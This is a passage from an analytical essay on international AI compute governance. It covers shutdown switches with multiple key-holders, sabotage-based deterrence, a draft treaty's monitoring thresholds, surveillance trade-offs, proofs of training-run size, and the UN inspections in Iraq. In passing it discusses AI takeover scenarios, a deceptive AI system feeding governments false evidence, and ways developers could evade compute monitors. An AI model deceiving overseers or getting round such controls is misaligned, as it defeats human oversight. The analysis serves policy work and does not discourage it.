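There are also technical remedies. Chips could report which version of the rules they run, although a state might claim that some chips are lost and cannot report. Approvers could keep their private keys in devices that number every document and will not sign two that conflict. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of such devices to further research.

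Another option is to accept the veto. If advanced AI threatens everyone, there is a case for allowing its development only with the consent of all the major powers. A state that had fallen behind might rarely use its veto, but could trade it for a slower pace or for access to the leader's technology. The threat that makes hostage-taking possible would then also give weaker states a say.

### A worked example with three key-holders

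Invented figures can show how much the number of signatures required for a stop matters. Three governments hold keys, and each decides independently whether to sign. If a stop is needed, each signs with probability 0.8, since some may doubt the evidence or hope to gain from the project. If the stop is abusive, each signs with probability 0.1.

When two signatures are needed, a necessary stop fails if nobody signs or only one government does. The chance of this is 0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.008 + 0.096, or 10.4%. An abusive stop succeeds if two or three governments sign, which has a chance of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The same method gives the other rows:

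| Signatures needed for a stop | Needed stops missed | Abusive stops that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

The best rule depends on the weight of each kind of mistake, which is how often the occasion for it arises multiplied by how much harm it does. Requiring two signatures instead of one adds 9.6 percentage points of missed stops and removes 24.3 points of abusive ones, so one signature is better than two only if missed stops weigh at least 2.5 times as much as abusive ones. Requiring three instead of two adds 38.4 points of missed stops and removes only 2.7 points of abusive ones, so it is worthwhile only if abusive stops weigh at least about 14 times as much as missed ones.

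Someone who expects a fast takeover that could kill most of humanity may therefore reasonably want a switch that any one government can use. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely but war between AI powers is likely would want the switch to require two or even three signatures. The two may agree on every probability in the table and still choose different rules.

The 0.1 chance that a key-holder agrees to an abusive stop also depends on who the target is. No government would sign a stop aimed at itself, so a rule that needs all three signatures protects each key-holder completely. If two signatures are enough, two governments can stop the third. The chance that they both agree to an abusive stop is 1% if they decide independently, but 10% if they are allies who always vote together. States with no key have no veto and depend entirely on the key-holders' restraint.

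### Votes that move together and signatures that come late

Governments rarely decide independently. They share intelligence, and evidence that alarms one is likely to alarm the others. If all three always voted the same way, the number of signatures would make no difference, and every rule would miss 20% of needed stops and allow 10% of abusive ones. If they voted together half the time and independently the other half, a two-signature rule would miss 15.2% of needed stops and allow 6.4% of abusive ones. A three-signature rule would allow about 5% of abusive stops, roughly fifty times the rate with fully independent votes.

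A deceptive AI system could lead governments to make the same mistake by showing them all the same false evidence. Additional key-holders improve the shutdown decision only if they have their own sources of information and their own experts to interpret it.

A deadline changes the results even more. Suppose that a stop must come within a day, and that a government willing to sign has only an even chance of deciding by then. The chance that a given government signs in time falls from 80% to 40%. Missed stops rise to 21.6% if one signature is needed, 64.8% if two are needed and 93.6% if all three are. Governments could save time by giving the decision to officials on permanent duty, but fewer people would then check it.

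With licences that expire, delay by governments stops the chips instead of keeping them running. This is safer in a takeover but causes accidental stops. Suppose chips need a new licence every day, and each of three governments independently fails to sign on time one day in a hundred, through a technical fault or an oversight. If all three must sign, the chips will stop by accident about 11 times a year. If only two must sign, the chips will stop by accident about once in nine years. Very short licences are therefore practical only if the chips can keep running when some key-holders fail to sign.

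### Agreements that check and agreements that enforce

States could also leave out the shutdown switch. Under what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, chips provide proof of what they have been used for without restricting that use. States that find a violation respond in other ways, probably by abandoning their own restraint. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work. A verification-based agreement gives rivals no way to shut down each other's chips, but it also provides no way to stop a runaway system in another country.

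Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simple model. Two blocs have an agreement worth 1 to each, and either may cheat and restart the race. Winning the race safely is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first cheater wins if it doesn't, cheating first has an expected value of *W* × (1 − *c*) × *w*. The agreement holds as long as this is less than 1.

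They conclude that a 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement if winning is worth 1.5 and the first cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning. The payoffs do not quite support this. With those numbers, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, slightly more than keeping the agreement. The threshold is 11.1%. At a 10% risk, the agreement holds only if the cheater's chance of winning is below 74%, which is the figure in their appendix. (Their main text also describes winning as worth at least 1.5 times as much as the agreement, but the argument needs at most, as the appendix has it.)

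The appendix also gives the wrong formula for the risk above which nobody would cheat, however good the odds of winning. It uses 1/*W*, but the payoffs imply 1 − 1/*W*. For a win worth 1.5, the correction lowers the threshold from 67% to 33%, which helps the case for an agreement.

The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. The table below gives the risk of catastrophe above which the agreement holds:

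| First cheater's chance of winning | Winning is worth 1.5 | Winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Holds at any risk | Holds at any risk above zero |
| 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |

Aarne and Petrie support the 10% figure with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They reason that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than this and could also end in a great-power war. But the model depends on what political leaders believe, and they may not share the researchers' view.

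The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing the race were worth 0.2, the threshold would rise from 11% to 15%. As with Carlsmith's race example, the answer depends on values that nobody has measured.

The state leading the race has the least reason to join an agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning and values a win 1.5 times as much as the agreement, it has an incentive to stay out unless it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state behind could offer concessions. If these made the agreement worth 10% more to the leader, the threshold would fall to about 8%.

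The comparison between the two kinds of agreement depends on *w*, the cheater's chance of winning. Under a verification-based agreement, a state that detects cheating can drop its own restraint at once, so *w* stays near 50%. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state that has secretly escaped the rules may race ahead while they still constrain its rival's chips. If this raises *w* to 90%, the agreement needs a perceived risk of 26% to survive. Aarne and Petrie therefore judge that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, if it addresses the risks that motivated it.

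A verification-based agreement can still fail badly. Each side keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, both could suddenly race to do everything it had prohibited. Automatic rules would be more stable if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, because the other side could not respond in time. Aarne and Petrie do not think such a quick advantage is currently plausible. People who expect AI systems to improve themselves within days or hours have more reason to accept automatic rules, despite the risk that a rival will use them as a weapon.

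### Shutdown by sabotage

States that cannot agree on a shutdown switch may still be able to stop each other's AI projects by force. That threat is the basis of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang coined the term by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

The argument begins with a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, the threatened state has a reason to act before the project succeeds. It can begin with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

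Large data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A state that expects sabotage before it can win has little reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this deterrence already exists without a treaty, and that states only need to share an understanding that it exists.

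Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to maintain the standoff, though not for decades. Under their proposal, states would agree not to fortify their data centres, just as a 1972 treaty limited missile defences, and would build them far from cities. They would explain their escalation steps in advance and allow inspections, so that rivals could leave ordinary commercial services alone. Joint off switches would let several states stop a project without an attack.

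Sabotage resembles a shutdown rule that requires only one signature. Any state capable of sabotage can act alone, on its own reading of the evidence, and the target has no veto. In the worked example, the one-signature rule almost never missed a needed stop but allowed 27.1% of abusive stops. Sabotage is also less reliable than a shutdown switch, and it can start a war.

Critics have focused on the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that AI development lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. No clear line separates acceptable projects from dangerous ones. States can see little of each other's work, may not know who sabotaged them, and cannot be sure they could retaliate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt, raises similar objections in *Refining MAIM*. It accepts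 the basic description of the rivalry but considers the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that states would believe the threats.

Deterrence of this kind requires states to follow one another's progress towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A state that overestimates its rival's progress may attack a harmless project, and one that underestimates it may act too late.

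Covert sabotage makes mistaken retaliation more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong on their own, which gives a saboteur cover. But deterrence works only if the target knows that its rival can and will interfere. Once states expect hidden sabotage, they may blame a rival for an ordinary breakdown and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Another dispute is whether threats of sabotage are legitimate. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called them "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state threatening to interfere with such a project is defending itself. This reply is persuasive when a project is clearly a bid for dominance, but much weaker when governments disagree about its purpose,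 which is also when they are most likely to make a mistake.

A leading state could also try to make its rivals less inclined to attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, observe that adversaries who perceive a threat may take extreme preventive action against the United States, even if AI could not in fact shift the balance of power as much as they fear. They examine a strategy in which the United States demonstrates that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. Giving rivals a veto over its development chips would be a strong demonstration, but a country in the lead would give up a lot by doing so.

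### Giving many states the power to stop AI

A proposal from 2026 would extend these powers to many states. An international body would gather most frontier compute into a few closely monitored sites and supervise AI development there. It could punish violations by restricting a state's access to advanced models and, in grave cases, to compute. Member states would also share an off switch that a minority of them, perhaps about 30%, could use. As a last resort, states with the military means could attack the sites, which would be far from cities.

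The low threshold is meant to prevent a group of states from shielding a dangerous project, while still requiring more than a few members to agree. With 20 members, six would have to sign. If they voted independently, with the same probabilities as in the three-government example, they would allow only 1.1% of abusive stops and almost never miss a needed one. This is far better than any rule for three key-holders.

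The improvement depends almost entirely on the states deciding independently. If the 20 states form three blocs of seven, seven and six members, and each bloc votes as one, every bloc can supply the required six signatures alone. The chance of an abusive stop then returns to 27.1%, the same as if any one of three governments could stop everyone. States tend to form blocs when they are afraid of one another, which is also when they are most likely to abuse the switch.

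The right to attack as a last resort weakens the quorum further, because a strong state that loses the vote can still act alone. Supporters see this right as protection against someone capturing the international body. This is a real concern because a body that controls most of the world's advanced compute would be a tempting target. But only states able to attack would have this protection, and the others would have to rely on the vote.

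### Limits on what a switch can reach

Designers can also make a shutdown less useful as a weapon by limiting what it stops. Aarne and Petrie suggest treating chips for AI research and development differently from chips that run finished models, especially in critical systems. The veto would apply only to the development chips. If a government refused to renew the rules, training would stop but hospitals and utilities would keep running, so threatening to refuse would give that government much less leverage.

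This limit works well against rivalry but less well against a takeover. It stops developers from training the next model, but a dangerous system may already be running, like the fictional Agent-5, on chips that the veto does not cover. A switch that leaves hospitals' and power companies' computers running might also leave running the machines that such a system depends on.

Governments could respond by creating two shutdown powers. Stopping development chips might need only one key-holder's approval, since an abusive stop would delay a rival's research by some weeks. Stopping all AI chips might need every key-holder's approval, since it could cripple an economy. In the three-government example, requiring every key-holder to approve would allow only 0.1% of abusive stops but would also block almost half of the needed ones. The arrangement is therefore safe only if people notice the danger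 while the AI system is still in development.

A second limit is a guaranteed minimum of computing, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. If the rules expired, chips would fall back on a permanent baseline that let small clusters with slow connections run anything and allowed certain approved work, such as running models already confirmed as safe. Governments could not use the system to censor small AI models everywhere, and a lapse in the rules would do less damage. Aarne and Petrie warn that a baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions, and they think major states would still refuse to give up advanced AI research indefinitely.

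Better algorithms would make the guaranteed allowance riskier over time. If the compute needed for a given task halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, a cluster of fixed size could do eight times as much after two years and about 180 times as much after five. Governments would then want to reduce the allowance, but it protects users only if governments cannot reduce it.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a related safeguard, a ratchet that lets rules become looser but never stricter. It would protect users from abusive rules in the future, but it would also prevent governments from forcing anyone to repair a flaw or from tightening the rules when new dangers appeared. It might suit the period after a serious AI incident, when governments could begin with strict limits and relax them as they learned more. Only specialised AI chips would be affected, because Aarne and Petrie would exclude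 personal communication devices from any system that can enforce rules.

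## Monitoring computing power: how much must be seen, and who sees it

Governments can't switch off chips they haven't found, and a rival will believe in a halt only if someone can check what those chips are doing. The fullest plan for this monitoring is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which would stop anyone from building superintelligence while still allowing the use of existing AI systems. They wrote it as a treaty, with thresholds, deadlines and inspection rights, so it shows concretely how much governments would need to see.

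### What the draft agreement would monitor

Member states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance, and anyone could carry out a smaller run without telling the authorities. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. People have downloaded many of those models and no government could recall the copies, so a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues kept the two main thresholds in the version of the proposal published in conference proceedings in 2026.

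A limit on hardware backs up the limits on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspectors. At half their top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small company could therefore train a modest model on undeclared chips, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

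Each government would submit a register of its clusters, with the location, type and number of chips in each, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and would update it every 90 days. Inspectors at the declared sites could use cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of the work the operator claims to have done. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to show the agreement's technical body all of its code and training data. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. The United States and China would also form the executive council that supervises the technical body, though other states might join them later.

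### Why the limits would have to shrink

Scher and colleagues assume that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. The limits would have to fall at the same rate to keep blocking the same abilities:

| Years since the limits took effect | Equivalent training limit | Equivalent cluster limit | Time 16 H100s would need to reach the banned level of ability |
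|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 chips | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 chips | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 chips | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 chips | 27 days |

The cluster limit would reach a single chip after about two and a half years, faster than governments could register the chips. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 or more H100s on the first day, clusters of 1,000 after ten days and clusters of 100 after a hundred days, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. By then the limit would be below two chips, and the draft lists the timetable for registering single chips as "Never".

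Lower limits would also shift monitoring from observing buildings to police work among citizens. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a data centre with 10,000 chips, because it needs a large building and a heavy power supply, but not 16 chips in an office. For clusters that small, Scher and colleagues rate four domestic methods as very useful: mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market.

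The threefold rate rests on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Carlsmith's figure, a halving every eight months, works out at 2.8-fold a year, but it also comes from Ho and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. Newer work gives no replacement rate, though Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites evidence that developers now produce strong reasoning models with a fraction of the compute that earlier ones needed. The cluster limit would reach one chip after four years if the compute needed halved each year, or after about 14 months if it fell tenfold each year.

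An average rate also hides sudden jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. Another jump of that size would lower the equivalent cluster limit from 16 chips to about two, perhaps with little warning.

Whether the limits have to shrink depends on which danger governments want to prevent. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a longer report, distinguishes between absolute and relative ability. If the danger comes from one developer being far ahead of the others, governments can concentrate on the few developers with the most compute, because better algorithms help those developers too. This is roughly the situation in a multipolar conflict, where rivals fear each other's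 lead. But a system able to overpower humanity would be just as dangerous if someone built it with little compute. States that mainly fear each other could therefore accept much narrower monitoring than states that mainly fear a takeover.

Developers might also divide a large run into pieces to avoid needing approval. Ansari describes a calculation by RAND researchers in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could pass as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Under the draft, each piece would be small enough to need no approval. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by treating any chips networked to work together as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the chips were connected. That is getting harder, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents and linked at ordinary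 internet speeds.

The draft also leaves a large gap because it mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues want states to stop before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a system exists, governments would have to monitor inference by checking what people ask AI systems to do, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive. In August 2025 they judged that existing systems did not obviously need such controls. AI systems have since taken on more of the work of AI research, so the gap may matter sooner than they expected.

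### From monitoring machines to monitoring people

Scher and colleagues do not want governments to inspect home computers, because they doubt it could work and consider it morally undesirable. They would instead restrict research to slow the progress that makes the limits shrink. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, the cluster limit would take about ten and a half years to fall to a single chip, instead of two and a half.

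The restrictions would cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Member states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, but could continue applied research in fields such as medical diagnosis. An agency in each country would stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in some organisations.

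Scher and colleagues think monitoring researchers is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Officials who watched only the 5,000 could miss it, so they might end up monitoring more researchers, just as they end up monitoring more chips.

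The main legal precedent for AI secrecy rules is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech. A similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce, because private companies and universities around the world already hold much of the relevant knowledge.

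Carlsmith has a related fear that international restraint in general tends to concentrate power, especially if it leaves room for safety research and for approving new systems. A flat ban on AI research might be simpler to enforce, but it could also stop safety research, which is a main reason for the halt. If safety research continues, somebody has to decide which projects count. Under the draft, a division of the technical body would set the criteria and could change them. The decisions would often be difficult, since a method for understanding why a model fails may also show how to make it more capable. Officials could then favour some laboratories over others, or block a critic's work by classifying it as dangerous.

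Carlsmith also worries that restraint could give authoritarian regimes an advantage, and he doubts that a body resembling a world government would be desirable even if it made a takeover less likely. He still supports building the ability to slow AI development, partly because slowing down may be the only way for a civilisation to survive a dangerous system.

### The surveillance objection

The records that help governments enforce a halt would also help a ruler who wanted to control the population. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive controls on compute could infringe civil liberties, leak private information and entrench authoritarian regimes, and add that "some things are better ungoverned". Their warning is more credible because they support using compute in AI policy and regard it as one of the most practical tools available.

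A small newspaper might train a model to search leaked government documents. At first, its run would fall well below the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP. If that threshold also fell threefold a year, it would be 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP after three years, which a single H100 could perform in a little over four days. The newspaper would then have to show officials its code and its training data, which are the leaked documents. The draft would log officials' access and stop inspectors from taking copies away, but officials would still have seen the documents.

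The draft's other records could also reveal more than a treaty needs:

| Record | Who would see it | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip clusters | The technical body, the United States and China | Which organisations have serious computing power, and where to attack it |
| Code and data for runs above the approval threshold | The technical body's staff, and American and Chinese inspectors for the code | A company's methods, or a newspaper's sources |
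| Interviews with researchers | American and Chinese officials, and possibly the researcher's own government | Who works with whom, and who disagrees with the authorities |
| Reports from whistleblowers | The technical body, the United States and China | People willing to inform on their own government |

The last row points to a conflict within the draft. The technical body would pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments so that each could check the other's compliance independently. But if an engineer reported a secret American or Chinese data centre, the report would also go to the government that built it. Another clause protects whistleblowers' identities, and negotiators would have to decide which clause takes priority.

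This monitoring could worsen a gradual loss of control, because the state would learn a lot about citizens while they learned little about it. Under the draft, sensitive sites such as military and intelligence data centres might receive lighter inspection. That makes sense between rivals who fear exposing their secrets, but it would leave the AI systems most useful for controlling a population under the least scrutiny. The head of the technical body could publish detailed findings about AI models if doing so might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A slow shift of decisions from people to machines would rarely meet that test, so the public might never see figures that could reveal the danger.

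Heim and colleagues suggest safeguards, including judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, public reports, and limits on the information regulators may request. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing, which would protect the newspaper. As algorithms improve, that exemption would come under the most pressure, because developers could do more and more with the exempt machines. Public reports would be easier to keep, because a government could publish yearly totals for declared compute, approved runs and inspections, including those at its own agencies, without revealing much about any one site.

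### Would the alternative be more authoritarian?

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could be misused, but argue that the world's current path carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. A halt would prevent this and give societies time to build institutions able to handle such power. Scher and colleagues also point out that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They propose reducing the remaining risk by sharing control among several states, defining officials' powers narrowly and making their work transparent.

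The strength of this argument depends partly on how long the halt lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that without an agreement there is a 30% chance that someone builds an obedient superintelligence, and that half of these cases end in lasting dictatorship, for a total risk of 15%. Suppose also that under the agreement there is a 1% chance each year that a government turns the monitoring system into a permanent means of repression. That risk would be about 5% after five years and pass 15% after about 16. Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last for decades. With these figures, their argument favours a short halt but not a long one, unless people use the time to reduce one of the two risks.

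The argument also assumes that someone will build superintelligence unless the agreement prevents it. If AI progress stalled, nobody would gain that kind of power, but the monitoring system would still exist. A gradual loss of control could take this form, and the agreement would then add to the danger without preventing a worse one.

Governments could also choose something between an unrestricted race and the full draft, such as monitoring only clusters of 10,000 chips or more, which they can probably find without searching small businesses. Scher and colleagues reply that secret projects would then use smaller clusters, and the threefold rate supports them over several years. But a narrow scheme might gain a year or two, and it would collect far less information about ordinary people and organisations.

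### Proof instead of surveillance

FlexHEGs would offer a more technical reply to the objection. The owner of a chip would prove one agreed fact and disclose as little as possible about anything else. A camera, by contrast, records whatever happens in front of it, and officials can later search the recording for something unrelated to the treaty.

The simplest example is a proof that a training run stayed under a limit. Suppose a developer says that a run used 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the 10²² limit, and wants to prove it without showing anyone the model. Ansari reviews a protocol by the researcher Shavit that suggests how this could work:

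1. During the run, the chips count their operations, and the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights. The copies divide the run into, say, 100 segments of 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each.
2. The chip calculates a hash of each saved copy. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint: changing even one weight changes it, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The chip signs the hashes and sends them to the inspectors, while the weights stay with the developer.
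3. At the end, the developer gives the inspectors a log with the number of operations in each segment and the hashes from its beginning and end.
4. The inspectors choose some segments at random. The developer loads the saved weights, code and data for those segments onto a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust.
5. The cluster checks that the weights match the hashes, then repeats the training for each segment. It compares the result with the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences, and reports only whether they match. It then erases everything.

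The inspectors learn the size of the run and whether the sample matched the log, but they do not see the weights, the training data or the developer's methods.

Random checks catch most cheating without a full rerun. Suppose the run really used 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and the developer hid the extra work in 20 of the 100 segments. Repeating the logged amount of work in one of those segments would not produce the right weights. If the inspectors test 10 segments, they have a 90% chance of choosing at least one false segment. If they test 20, the chance is more than 99%.

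A developer could also leave part of the run out of the log, so the inspectors have to account for all the time the chips were busy. At half speed, 16 H100s would finish a run of 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in about six days. If the chips were busy for ten days, the developer must prove that they did something else during the other four. This check works only for chips the inspectors know about, so inspectors still need to search for undeclared sites, even though privacy-preserving methods can limit what they see at declared ones.

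A FLOP count also doesn't measure how good the algorithm was. A developer with a better method could stay under the limit and still produce a dangerous model. The draft therefore requires developers to use only approved techniques, and inspectors read the code to check. Ansari describes flexHEG designs that might also prove facts about the data or techniques used in training. But proving that a whole program contains no forbidden idea would be much harder than proving a FLOP count, because inspectors would first have to define the idea precisely enough for a machine to check.

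FlexHEG's distinction therefore helps against snooping but less against coercion. A proof that a model did not use a certain dataset could show that a company left out stolen medical records. A government could use the same proof to make developers show that their models had never learned from banned books. It would learn nothing else about the models, but censorship would become easier and more reliable. Shared control over the rules on the chips might stop one government from adding this demand for everyone, but that government could still pass a law requiring its own citizens to provide the proof.

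### How ready the methods are

Ansari assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware: seven that monitor chips, six that verify claims about them and seven that enforce rules. The four ratings range from usable now to speculative. Some methods receive more than one rating, usually because one version is closer to use than another. The table shows some of the methods that matter most for a treaty. The last column is based on how each method works and is not part of Ansari's assessment.

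| Method | Readiness according to Ansari | What the monitoring side would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Potentially anything at the site |
| Measuring power use | Usable now for rough detection | The size of a site and how busy it is |
| Register of chips | Needs engineering work | Who has chips, and where |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Needs research and development | The amount of computing |
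| Proof of a training run | Needs research and development | Whether a sample matches the log |
| FlexHEG proofs | Needs research and development | One agreed fact |
| Joint digital approval of training runs | Speculative | That someone wants to start a run |

Ansari concludes that the methods most needed to verify a treaty are also the least developed. Physical inspection and power measurement are exceptions, since they suit a treaty and governments could use them today. But inspectors can see private information unrelated to compliance, and a power meter cannot distinguish an AI run from a climate simulation. Most methods that would reveal only what a treaty needs cannot be used yet.

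Even some of the usable methods have had only limited tests. In one set of experiments, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the computer operators were not trying to fool it. Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who were. No one has published figures on how often power measurements would lead to false accusations. A few false alarms might be tolerable within one country, but between suspicious rivals each one could set off a crisis.

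Ansari does not expect any chip to be tamper-proof. A well-equipped state could open and alter one chip, but altering thousands would be impractical. The realistic aim is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspectors do when they seal equipment. A hidden flaw inserted at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect a whole production run.

These ratings all rest on one author's reading of published work. Companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private, and a panel of engineers might disagree with some of the ratings. But Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the present. They think secure chips that inspectors could monitor remotely are probably two to five years away, and that putting them into use will take longer still, so their draft begins with inspectors on site.

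Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop chips that reliably count their own operations, and that these would take another four years to become widespread. If algorithms improved threefold a year over those five and a half to eight years, the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would have to fall to between 2.4 × 10²¹ and 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, both in the range that the draft originally leaves unmonitored. Unless research slows down, governments may have to extend their monitoring to much smaller computers before the less intrusive chips arrive.

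Governments may also lose the ability to require such chips. They can do so now because only a few companies make advanced processors, but other countries are building their own chip industries. Ansari estimates that governments could lose this ability between about 2032 and 2036. Work that began in 2026 would finish between about 2032 and 2034, so even a few years' delay could be too long.

Until then, a state that does not want foreign inspectors to examine its work has one other choice under the draft, which is to switch off the chips involved. The draft requires this if inspectors cannot confirm what a set of chips is doing. Checking that a chip is off reveals almost nothing about its owner, but the owner loses the use of the chip.

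## What arms control and crisis communication between rivals have shown

No treaty has yet sent inspectors into a rival state's AI projects, but inspectors have worked in weapons programmes for decades, often in states that distrusted the governments behind the inspections. In one case, spies reportedly hid their own equipment inside the inspectors' equipment.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

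After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons, handled the nuclear part. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Both had the right to enter any site at any time and to question anyone.

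By 1999 UNSCOM inspectors had accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999). They had also overseen or confirmed the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. But Iraq concealed the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995.

UNSCOM also watched Iraqi sites by video, eventually more than 300 of them. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post* that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages were valuable to American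 military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. According to Gellman's sources, officials considered the risk of discrediting international inspections and took it because they thought discovery unlikely.

The American government never confirmed this operation. It did confirm another, known to UNSCOM's leaders, that intercepted the radio traffic Iraq used to hide weapons from inspectors. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the relay operation was different because it reportedly ran without UNSCOM's knowledge and outside its mandate. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed extra antennas.

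The reports of early 1999 supported a complaint that Iraq had made for years, and they strengthened calls to abolish UNSCOM, which the Security Council replaced that December. They did not cause the break, because the inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. UN inspectors did not return until late 2002. A few months later the United States invaded to end weapons programmes that Iraq had already stopped.

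Iraq had obstructed inspectors most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the security service that both hid weapons documents and protected him. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which inspection thorough enough to reassure one side can put the other in danger. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) adds another explanation, that Iraq's leaders expected sanctions to continue whether or not they revealed more, and that they struggled to control their own officials. If so, even inspections that leaked nothing might not have prevented the war.

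As remedies, the UN panel proposed that inspectors should work for the UN wherever possible instead of being on loan from governments, and that the UN should buy monitoring technology independently. It also proposed that intelligence agencies could give information to the inspectors but should get none back.

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues takes almost the opposite approach. Its technical body would pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Equal access would remove the complaint that only one power benefits, but it would also guarantee that whatever inspectors learn reaches a rival's government. Other member states would expose their sites to both powers, perhaps without seeing anything in return.

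### Iran and the attack on inspected sites

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive IAEA inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), IAEA reports showed that Iran continued to comply at first, but complied less and less as American sanctions tightened.

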